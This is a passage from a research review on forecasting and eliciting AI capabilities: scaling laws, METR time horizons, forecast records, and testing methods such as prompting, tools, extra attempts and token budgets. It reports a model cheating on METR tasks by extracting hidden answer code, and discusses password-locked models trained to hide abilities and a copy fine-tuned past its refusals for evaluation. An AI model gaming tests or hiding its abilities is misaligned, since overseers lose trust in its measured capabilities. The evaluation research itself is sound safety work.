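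The fixed lead of 975 steps also depended on the training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), the gap between the alarm and the ability more than doubled. A proportional rule worked better. Induction appeared at about 1.19 times the step when the alarm went off, with a predicted window of 1.11 to 1.36 times. If the alarm went off at step 5,000, the ability should appear at around step 5,950, and almost certainly between 5,550 and 6,800. The rule was right in all five runs of a final test.

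This early evidence comes from one author using a single consumer graphics card, covers one simple ability, and relies on advance registrations that the author kept in a public code repository instead of filing them with a third party. Public models from three families did show the component forming before the ability, but each public training setup has only one run, so they can't be used to test the timing forecasts. The harder obstacle is that researchers already knew what comes before induction, but they don't know of any comparable component for finding software flaws or deceiving an overseer. A more general signal that didn't need such knowledge looked impressive in Howe's other experiments but failed when he retested it on new runs.

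The warning also comes late, after more than four-fifths of the training needed for the ability to appear. That leaves a developer time to pause or tighten security, but probably not to build a new safeguard.

### How often the forecasts work

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. They found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

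Small experimental choices also changed the results. To compare models trained on different data, a forecaster has to measure their loss on the same text. When Lourie and colleagues switched that text from web pages to computer code, their conclusion about which training data was better for one task reversed. They also compared 10 tasks that appeared in two projects, and three followed different trends in each. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one project and improved steadily in the other, which used a different number of answer options.

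Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion weights. They fitted a law that predicts accuracy directly from compute, without using the loss, in the same form as OpenAI's law for HumanEval. After adjusting for guessing, they used runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to forecast the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. Across 12 tests, the average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

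Krajewski and colleagues also compared the direct law with the two-step method. The direct law had an average relative error of about 2%, while the two-step forecasts were off by more than 6%. The two-step curves often fitted the small models very well but predicted the large ones poorly. They attribute this to errors in the first step growing in the second, as in the example of the loss that was off by 0.06.

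These findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed, with 20 tokens of text for every weight, and fitted the law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. They were forecasting how abilities that had already appeared would grow on 12 popular tests, and they extrapolated only a short distance. When they trained on general web text alone, the models' programming and mathematics stayed at chance, so there was no growth to forecast. Lourie and colleagues included tasks on which models had not yet risen above chance. They note that better techniques may make forecasts more reliable, and the direct law may be one such technique.

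*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) summarises research that fits this reading. Careful choice of metrics reduces the irregularity but doesn't remove it, and loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stays the same. Developers often change their data between models to try to add abilities, so this condition is likely to fail when a forecast matters most.

### The best that others have achieved with the same compute

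A forecaster can also estimate how well the best models do with a given amount of pretraining compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores on six tests for about 5,000 existing models and evaluated more than 2,000 others. The models had undergone many kinds of further training. For each test, the researchers estimated the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute would exceed.

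An S-shaped curve relates models' test scores to the logarithm of their training compute. The fit penalizes a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as a score the same distance below it, so only about 2% of models lie above the curve. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve gives 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on the hardest level of a mathematics test.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the curves last by fitting them to models from one period and comparing them with models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The mathematics curve kept rising, and for a model with 13 billion weights, the estimated score near the top of the range went from 3% for the earliest models to 94% for the latest. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it went from 15% to 52%.

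Overseers shouldn't use the 98% curve as an upper bound. About one model in fifty exceeds it by design, and an error of 2 percentage points in its coverage could double that share. The curve also reflects the methods that developers have used so far, and a better method could raise every score, as happened in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues limited their checks over time to the range of compute that both periods shared. Their results are good evidence about the next models of a familiar size but much weaker evidence about a model larger than any in the data.

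The work does help show which abilities depend on pretraining. Models fresh from pretraining were already close to the curve on tests of knowledge but far below it on mathematics and following instructions, so most of the achievable score in those two areas came from later training.

### Why reinforcement learning weakens these forecasts

Pretraining compute doesn't measure how much reinforcement learning a developer has done. Two models with the same pretraining can end up with very different skills, depending on the tasks, rewards and length of their reinforcement learning. The loss law also stops being useful for forecasting at this stage, because the model is no longer trained to predict ordinary text.

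*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a model's pretraining loss strongly predicted its score after a set amount of reinforcement learning, and did so better than it predicted the score just before reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more text also improved faster during reinforcement learning. A forecaster therefore needs to know at least the pretraining and reinforcement learning budgets, and to estimate how they interact.

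Researchers have started to look for laws that predict the second part. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a curve to the early part of a run and extends it. In a run that took 100,000 GPU-hours, equal to a thousand chips working for about four days, the final performance closely matched the extended curve. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses mathematics training on models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights to predict results for a model with 72 billion. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions in two computer games for up to a hundred times more compute. The choice of metric matters here too, since the predictions worked much better for Elo, a rating used in chess, than for the average game score.

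The main difficulty is predicting the ceiling at which reinforcement learning stops helping. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that the ceiling varies by method, and that a method which looks better in a short run can do worse in a long one. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* warns that runs which stop before approaching the ceiling can't reliably show where it is.

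Suppose the gain in a model's score after *C* units of reinforcement learning compute is *G*/(1 + *M*/*C*), where *G* is the ceiling and *M* is the compute needed to reach half of it. One method has a ceiling of 60 points and *M* = 100, and another has a ceiling of 90 points and *M* = 150. After 10 units, they have gained 5.5 and 5.6 points, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. After 1,000 units, they have gained 55 and 78. A developer that had tested both for only 10 units would have no basis for choosing between the two forecasts.

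These studies also cover mathematics and games, where a program can check each result. It isn't clear how well their scaling laws apply to long tasks such as breaking into a network, or to skills that a model picks up while training for something else. A developer forecasting how many servers its next model will break into should therefore state the planned reinforcement learning as well as the pretraining compute, and revise the forecast once the early part of the reinforcement-learning curve is available.

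## Extrapolating from earlier models, and how such forecasts have fared

Forecasting a model's abilities from its training compute requires knowing the developer's compute budget, which is usually secret for leading models. Release dates and test scores are mostly public, so several methods extend the trend in what finished models from many developers can do. People have published enough dated forecasts of this kind for others to check their accuracy.

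### A few abilities behind many tests

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used this pattern to forecast scores. They applied principal component analysis to a table of existing results, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, to find the weighted combinations of columns that best account for the differences between models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that one combination explained about 80% of the variation in scores. Ruan and colleagues interpreted that combination as a general capability factor, but used the top three combinations in their own forecasts.

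Suppose the weights on three benchmarks are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, and a model scores 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations above average. Its general capability is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.3. If an S-curve fitted to other models gives the score on a fourth benchmark as σ(1.5 × 1.3 − 1), the forecast is 72%. For a model with a general capability of 0.3, the forecast would be 37%.

Forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet also requires knowing how capability grows with compute, which differs between families of models. Pimpale and colleagues point out that forecasters can't place a new family on the scale until someone has tested some of its members, and that a forecast based on one family's compute will tend to be too low because it leaves out the better methods that later families will use. The method is therefore better suited to predicting a larger version of a known model than next year's designs.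 Overseers should also worry about the 20% of variation that the main factor leaves out, since an unusual talent for breaking into servers would show up there.

### From release date to benchmark score

Pimpale and colleagues wanted to forecast the best agent available at a given time, using only public information. Their main method has two steps:

1. Fit a straight line to the ratings of leading models by release date. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. It uses Elo ratings, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of comparisons.
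2. Fit an S-curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score.

Release date predicts capability only because compute grows and methods improve over time, so the forecast assumes that developers will keep advancing both at the same overall rate.

The researchers compared this method with five others in a backtest, forecasting past results using only earlier data. They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date, then used each method to predict the second, third and fourth groups, fitting it each time to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) for leading models on six benchmarks, where 0.10 is 10 percentage points.

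| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through the Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the general capability factor | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The general factor did best, but Pimpale and colleagues used Elo ratings because almost every leading model has one, while calculating the general factor takes a full set of benchmark scores. The backtest is weak evidence about long forecasts because some of its test periods lasted only two months.

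They then forecast scores on three benchmarks for agents. SWE-bench Verified contains real software bugs to fix, Cybench contains security exercises, and RE-Bench contains machine learning research problems, scored so that 1 matches human experts. The low-elicitation forecasts assume a simple scaffold with three tools and at most 50 messages. The high-elicitation forecasts also use the best publicly reported results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, fixed about 33% of the SWE-bench Verified bugs with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

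| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | Forecast date for a high score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates in the last column assume high elicitation, except for RE-Bench.

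*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 81%. The high-elicitation forecast was therefore 6 points too high, within the typical error of the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues had expected any error to be an underestimate. They had fitted their curves almost entirely to models that didn't reason at length before answering, and warned that the new reasoning models might make the forecast too low.

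The six-point miss is bigger than it sounds, because scores rise slowly near the top of an S-curve. In log-odds, the scale on which an S-curve becomes a straight line, the actual rise from 62% to 81% is about two-thirds of the predicted rise from 62% to 87%. An overseer who had relied on the low-elicitation forecast would have been 27 points away from the public record, although that forecast described a deliberately simple agent.

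### Measuring progress in human working time

Benchmark scores are hard to extrapolate for long because they can't exceed 100%. METR measures progress on a scale with no maximum. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR estimates it as follows:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software. The length of a task is the average time of the successful attempts, or an estimate if nobody succeeded.
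2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits an S-curve in which the agent's chance of success falls as the logarithm of the task's length rises.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is *P*(*t*) = σ(*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 320 minutes and *β* is 0.6, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of 320 minutes, an 80% chance for one of about 65 minutes and a 28% chance for one of 16 hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the agent may finish them much faster than a person would.

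In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The longest horizon in its table was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's estimate of how long horizons took to double depended on which models it included. A horizon of 320 minutes that doubles every *d* days becomes 320 × 2^(365/*d*) minutes after one year.

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast horizon after one year |
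|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

All three forecasts start from the same measurement and table, yet the highest is nearly five times the lowest. The forecast from the longest series uses the most data but assumes a constant rate of progress since 2019, while the one from the shortest series reflects recent methods but rests on fewer models. If a safeguard is required once models reach a horizon of 40 hours, a developer has about 19 months to build it at the slowest rate of progress and less than nine months at the fastest.

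The starting point is also uncertain, but this matters less. In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reported a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If horizons double every 131 days, a 20% cut makes the forecast date about six weeks later.

### Why horizons above 16 hours are unreliable

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours. It also reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

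Five tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 50% would pass between one and four of them about 94% of the time if it attempted each once. Most of the evidence for a long horizon therefore comes from shorter tasks, and if a model passes nearly all of those, the results do little to limit how long its horizon might be. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR already described its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated.

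Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected cheating attempts and whether it counted them as successes. A larger computing budget can also lengthen a measured horizon.

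The human times are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but including the failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

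Multiplying every horizon by 2.3 shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. Models would still reach a fixed threshold about five months earlier, at a doubling time of 131 days. ErnestScribbler also identified a bias that could change the slope, but could not test for it. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and progress would look slower than it was.

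A deeper problem is that a very long task may be only a collection of shorter ones. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a team can divide a month-long software project into parts but can't usefully divide the work of fixing a single bug. If agents could divide all large projects this way, one that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of any size, and a longer horizon would mean little. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because the people on a project also need some sense of the whole. One of her colleagues at METR has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a task would take a large team instead of one person.

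METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used tests relevant to AI research and development, and its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

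These results make it risky to apply a trend from software tasks to other work, even within AI research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate how long a real research task AI can complete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on only 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026.

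### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other trend line forecasters commonly extend is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks using the standard statistical model from educational testing. Epoch estimates the ability of every AI model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, so it can compare two models tested on different benchmarks through other models tested on both. When old benchmarks saturate, Epoch can extend the scale by adding harder ones.

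Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A point on the index has no direct practical meaning, so forecasting whether a model could take over a network also requires converting points into a success rate or a time horizon, which introduces another source of error.

Both trend lines assume a steady pace of improvement, which may no longer hold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined internal data at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, from August to October 2026. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's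 use of AI in its own research, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. If AI systems are speeding up the work that improves them, a straight line through past scores will give forecasts that are too low.

Outsiders can't fully verify this finding. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material. The index may also overstate the real improvement, because the tasks it measures are easy to check. Part of the acceleration shows up only in models that Anthropic had not yet released. An earlier estimate was 1.7 times, and METR's figure on the same kind of index rose to 1.9 times once it included newer internal models. Forecasters who use only public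 models may therefore not notice a change of pace until some months after it starts.

### Learning from tests that models have outgrown

Even after a benchmark has saturated, transcripts of models' work may still show which model is more capable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, tested this on past models.

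The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. For each period, they counted a question as saturated if the three best models of the previous period had all answered it correctly. They then tried to predict each new model's capability on the remaining, harder questions, using only transcripts in which it had solved a saturated one. In the most successful method, a language model judged which of two transcripts showed more capability, and the researchers used comparisons with older models of known ability to place the new model on a scale.

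Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, this method had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. Methods based on the length and style of the transcripts, or on scoring one transcript at a time, had errors of 0.86 to 1.01. But the baseline was easy to beat because it assigned every new model the average ability of the previous period's models. A forecaster who expected models to keep improving would also have beaten it.

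The method failed on the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. In mathematics, its average squared error was 0.24 for the three new models that did not reason at length and 6.20 for the five that did. It underestimated each of the five by 2.1 to 3.0 units. If the estimate implied a 50% chance of success on a typical question, an error of that size would mean the true chance was about 89% to 95%. Hiding the models' written reasoning from the judge reduced the average squared error only to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text was not the whole cause.

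In coding and cybersecurity, the pairwise method worked well in both periods tested. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten periods. It also depends on seeing what models write while they work. Removing their reasoning made the error three or four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science, and developers often withhold the reasoning of their leading models. In coding, the method still beat the baseline on six such models without their reasoning. Overseers could use transcripts to rank models similar to earlier ones, but a low estimate for a model trained in a new way would be poor evidence that it is safe.

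### The record of human forecasts

Cotra published her predictions for 2026 on January 14, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Going from five hours to 40 in a year takes three doublings, or one every 122 days. Two weeks later, METR reported a doubling time of 89 days, which would put the horizon above her 80th percentile if it held all year.

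By March 5 Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours. It also solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Cotra now guessed that agents would have horizons of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure them. METR may not have tasks long enough to check this new forecast.

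*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than most forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, graded its predictions for 2025 and found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something the scenario expected after 12 months would take about 18. They later raised this preliminary estimate to about 75%. The estimate depends on how they combine the results. In the first assessment, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories already gave 75%. Coding time horizons advanced at 104% of the pace in their central model but 66% of the pace in a graph they had published, because the graph contained an error.

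The Forecasting Research Institute runs panels that compare experts with superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a member of one of these panels, compared its forecasts and others with 18 months of actual progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The institute also reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

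| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters in Todd's comparison | An 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | Combined annualised revenue of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
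| *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Respondents to a survey of forecasters | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 81% |
| *AI 2027* | Annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd's title fairly summarizes most of these results, but they provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests. They all come from one period of fast progress, and a single cause, such as better reinforcement learning, can raise many scores at once. Anyone inclined to expect fast progress would have looked skilled, whether or not they understood its causes. Todd, Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own forecasts. Forecasters did better on wider effects. Todd and most others correctly expected no large change in employment or economic output by late 2026.

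### Errors of pace and unforeseen methods

Many of these forecasts identified the right trend but got its speed wrong. Todd correctly expected that pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and scaffolding would all keep producing gains. But in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. On an S-curve, going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a test on which models score almost nothing can be closer to saturation than it looks.

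Forecasters can reduce this kind of error by giving separate forecasts for several doubling times and revising them as results arrive. One new result may not help much in choosing between them. In two and a half months, a horizon of five hours would grow to about 6.5 hours with a doubling time of 196.5 days and to about 9 hours with one of 89 days. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes both.

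A new method causes a different kind of error, because it changes how the things being measured relate to each other. The judges of transcripts had learned what a capable answer looked like before reasoning models existed, and no adjustment for pace would have corrected their judgments. Mathematics may be another case. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. Todd reports that an AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, although nobody has formally validated the proof. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he thought that solving hard problems with known answers might be quite different from producing new ideas.

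Forecasters can also foresee a method but overestimate how quickly it will produce results. Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning could bring time horizons to eight hours by August 2025, but *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reported that this had not happened. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than the earlier rate but without a large jump. He then apparently erred in the other direction, as forecasters may do when they correct for a previous surprise. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected AI progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

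## Finding the most a trained model can do

Once a model exists, a developer can test it directly instead of extrapolating from its predecessors, but the first score usually understates what the model can do. In 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested the model on questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. It scored 0% because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply with requests, search the web and work on biology problems. The copy scored above a human expert baseline of about 20% (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

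Refusal is only one cause of a low first score. Testers often start with a single prompt, basic tools, one attempt and a tight limit on how many tokens the model may use. A method that would raise the score may also not have been invented yet. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have sometimes drawn new abilities out of models long after release. Testers can address these causes by improving the prompt, adding tools, allowing more attempts and then longer ones, and finally training the model on the task, which is roughly the order of the resources these steps require.

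### Expressing an improvement as training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute *C*, without the improvement.
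2. Measure its score with the improvement.
3. Estimate the training compute *C*′ that a model would need to reach the second score without the improvement.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

Toolformer was a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The tools helped more on those tests than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

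| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Training to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts and mathematics | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
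| A scaffold that plans and retries | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times higher |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Training to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a 20-fold increase would. Their one-time cost was typically below 1% of the original training cost. Someone who could never afford to train a leading model could therefore make an existing one much more capable.

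Each figure applies only to the test behind it. The gain of 3,900 mostly reflects how slowly extra pretraining improves instruction-following, so it doesn't mean the model became thousands of times better. Davidson and colleagues also took their data from other people's papers, had little confidence in any single estimate, and did not know how much several techniques would gain in combination. Some of these gains are no longer available to testers, because developers now build the techniques into their models. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* puts the gain from training models to reason before answering at about 10 on three tests. A tester who asks such a model to think step by step will gain much less than testers did in 2022.

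### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Rewriting a prompt takes little besides staff time. Further rewriting no longer helps once new prompts, written by different people, fail to raise the score on tasks that nobody used to choose the prompt. Even then, the model may have abilities that no prompt has revealed. To study this, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Their paper, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, reports that simple prompting often fails to bring out everything a model can do. According to a summary of *The Elicitation Game*, which also used password-locked models, fine-tuning worked best, solved examples in the prompt worked fairly well, and directly changing the model's internal activations was not effective.

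Tools can make a larger difference, depending on the task. *Proof of Time* (2026), a test of judgements about scientific ideas, found that accuracy on one family of tasks rose from near zero to about two-thirds when models had tools to search the evidence. But a web browser barely helped gpt-oss on cybersecurity puzzles. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

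A better scaffold may raise a score only because it makes the agent faster. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reran agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands, with up to 32 times the original time limit. Most of the difference between scaffolds disappeared when the slower one had more time. Testers comparing two scaffolds should therefore extend the time limit for both before concluding that one gives the model a new ability.

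### More attempts

Ten attempts use ten times as much compute as one, unless they share a fixed budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits of increasing the budget and of splitting it between attempts. McFadyen and several co-authors work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The table shows averages across six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

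| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Gain from the larger budget, in points | Success in one run with the whole budget | Success in any of ten runs that share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 42% | 61% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 63% | 65% |
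| Terminal-Bench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software bugs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67% | 70% |

Extra attempts helped most on the two tests where the model only has to write an answer. On the others, each attempt needs a long run to make progress, so ten short runs beat one long run only near the largest budget. Some of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath when their budget was split across several attempts.

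The last column counts a task as solved if any of the ten runs succeeded. This overstates what a user gets when nobody can tell which answer is right, as with medical advice. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that the difficulty of picking the right answer limits the practical value of extra attempts. A common remedy is to take the most frequent answer, but this did not improve gpt-oss's results on a multiple-choice biology test.

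When a program can check each attempt, extra attempts keep improving results for much longer. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to gpt-oss's results on professional-level security puzzles and estimated that the model would solve 75% of them with 367 attempts at each. They thought this many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter an attacker who had to stay unnoticed on a live system.

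Telling a model whether its answer was right can also help within a single run. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers added 25 points when they learned whether each one was correct, and 9 points when they did not. Testers should give this feedback if a real user would have it, which is true of a hacker trying an exploit but not of someone planning a year-long fraud.

### Longer attempts

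A longer run lets an agent explore, notice mistakes and try again. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, tested how much this matters on cybersecurity tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the software summarized older parts of the record so the agent could keep working. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than typical tests allowed, while older models gained less from larger budgets.

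An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Running 71 tasks five times each at that average would cost about $3,550, which is small for a company that trains such models. Raising the limit further quickly becomes expensive, because each additional gain of the same size requires doubling the tokens.

Irregular proposes deciding when to stop by calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already failed. AISI suggests setting the budget near the lowest point. That budget suits someone buying useful work, but it can miss dangerous capabilities that an attacker would pay more to use. Suppose an attempt costs $3 and succeeds 15% of the time with a low limit, but costs $10 and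 succeeds 25% of the time with a high limit. The cost per success doubles from $20 to $40, but an attacker who needs to break into one hospital would gladly pay the extra $20.

To find the most a model can do, testers should instead check whether its score is still rising as its token budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues subtract the score at half the largest budget from the score at the full budget, then divide by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, to get the gain per tenfold increase in budget. A model that scores 58% with 5 million tokens and 60% with 10 million is gaining about 6.6 points per tenfold increase. They treat a gain below one point as weak growth. By this standard, all ten models they examined on AISI's cybersecurity puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens, while all six models on HealthBench had levelled off within the usual budget. A later AISI study, *More compute, more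 capability* (2026), suggests that extra compute helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code.

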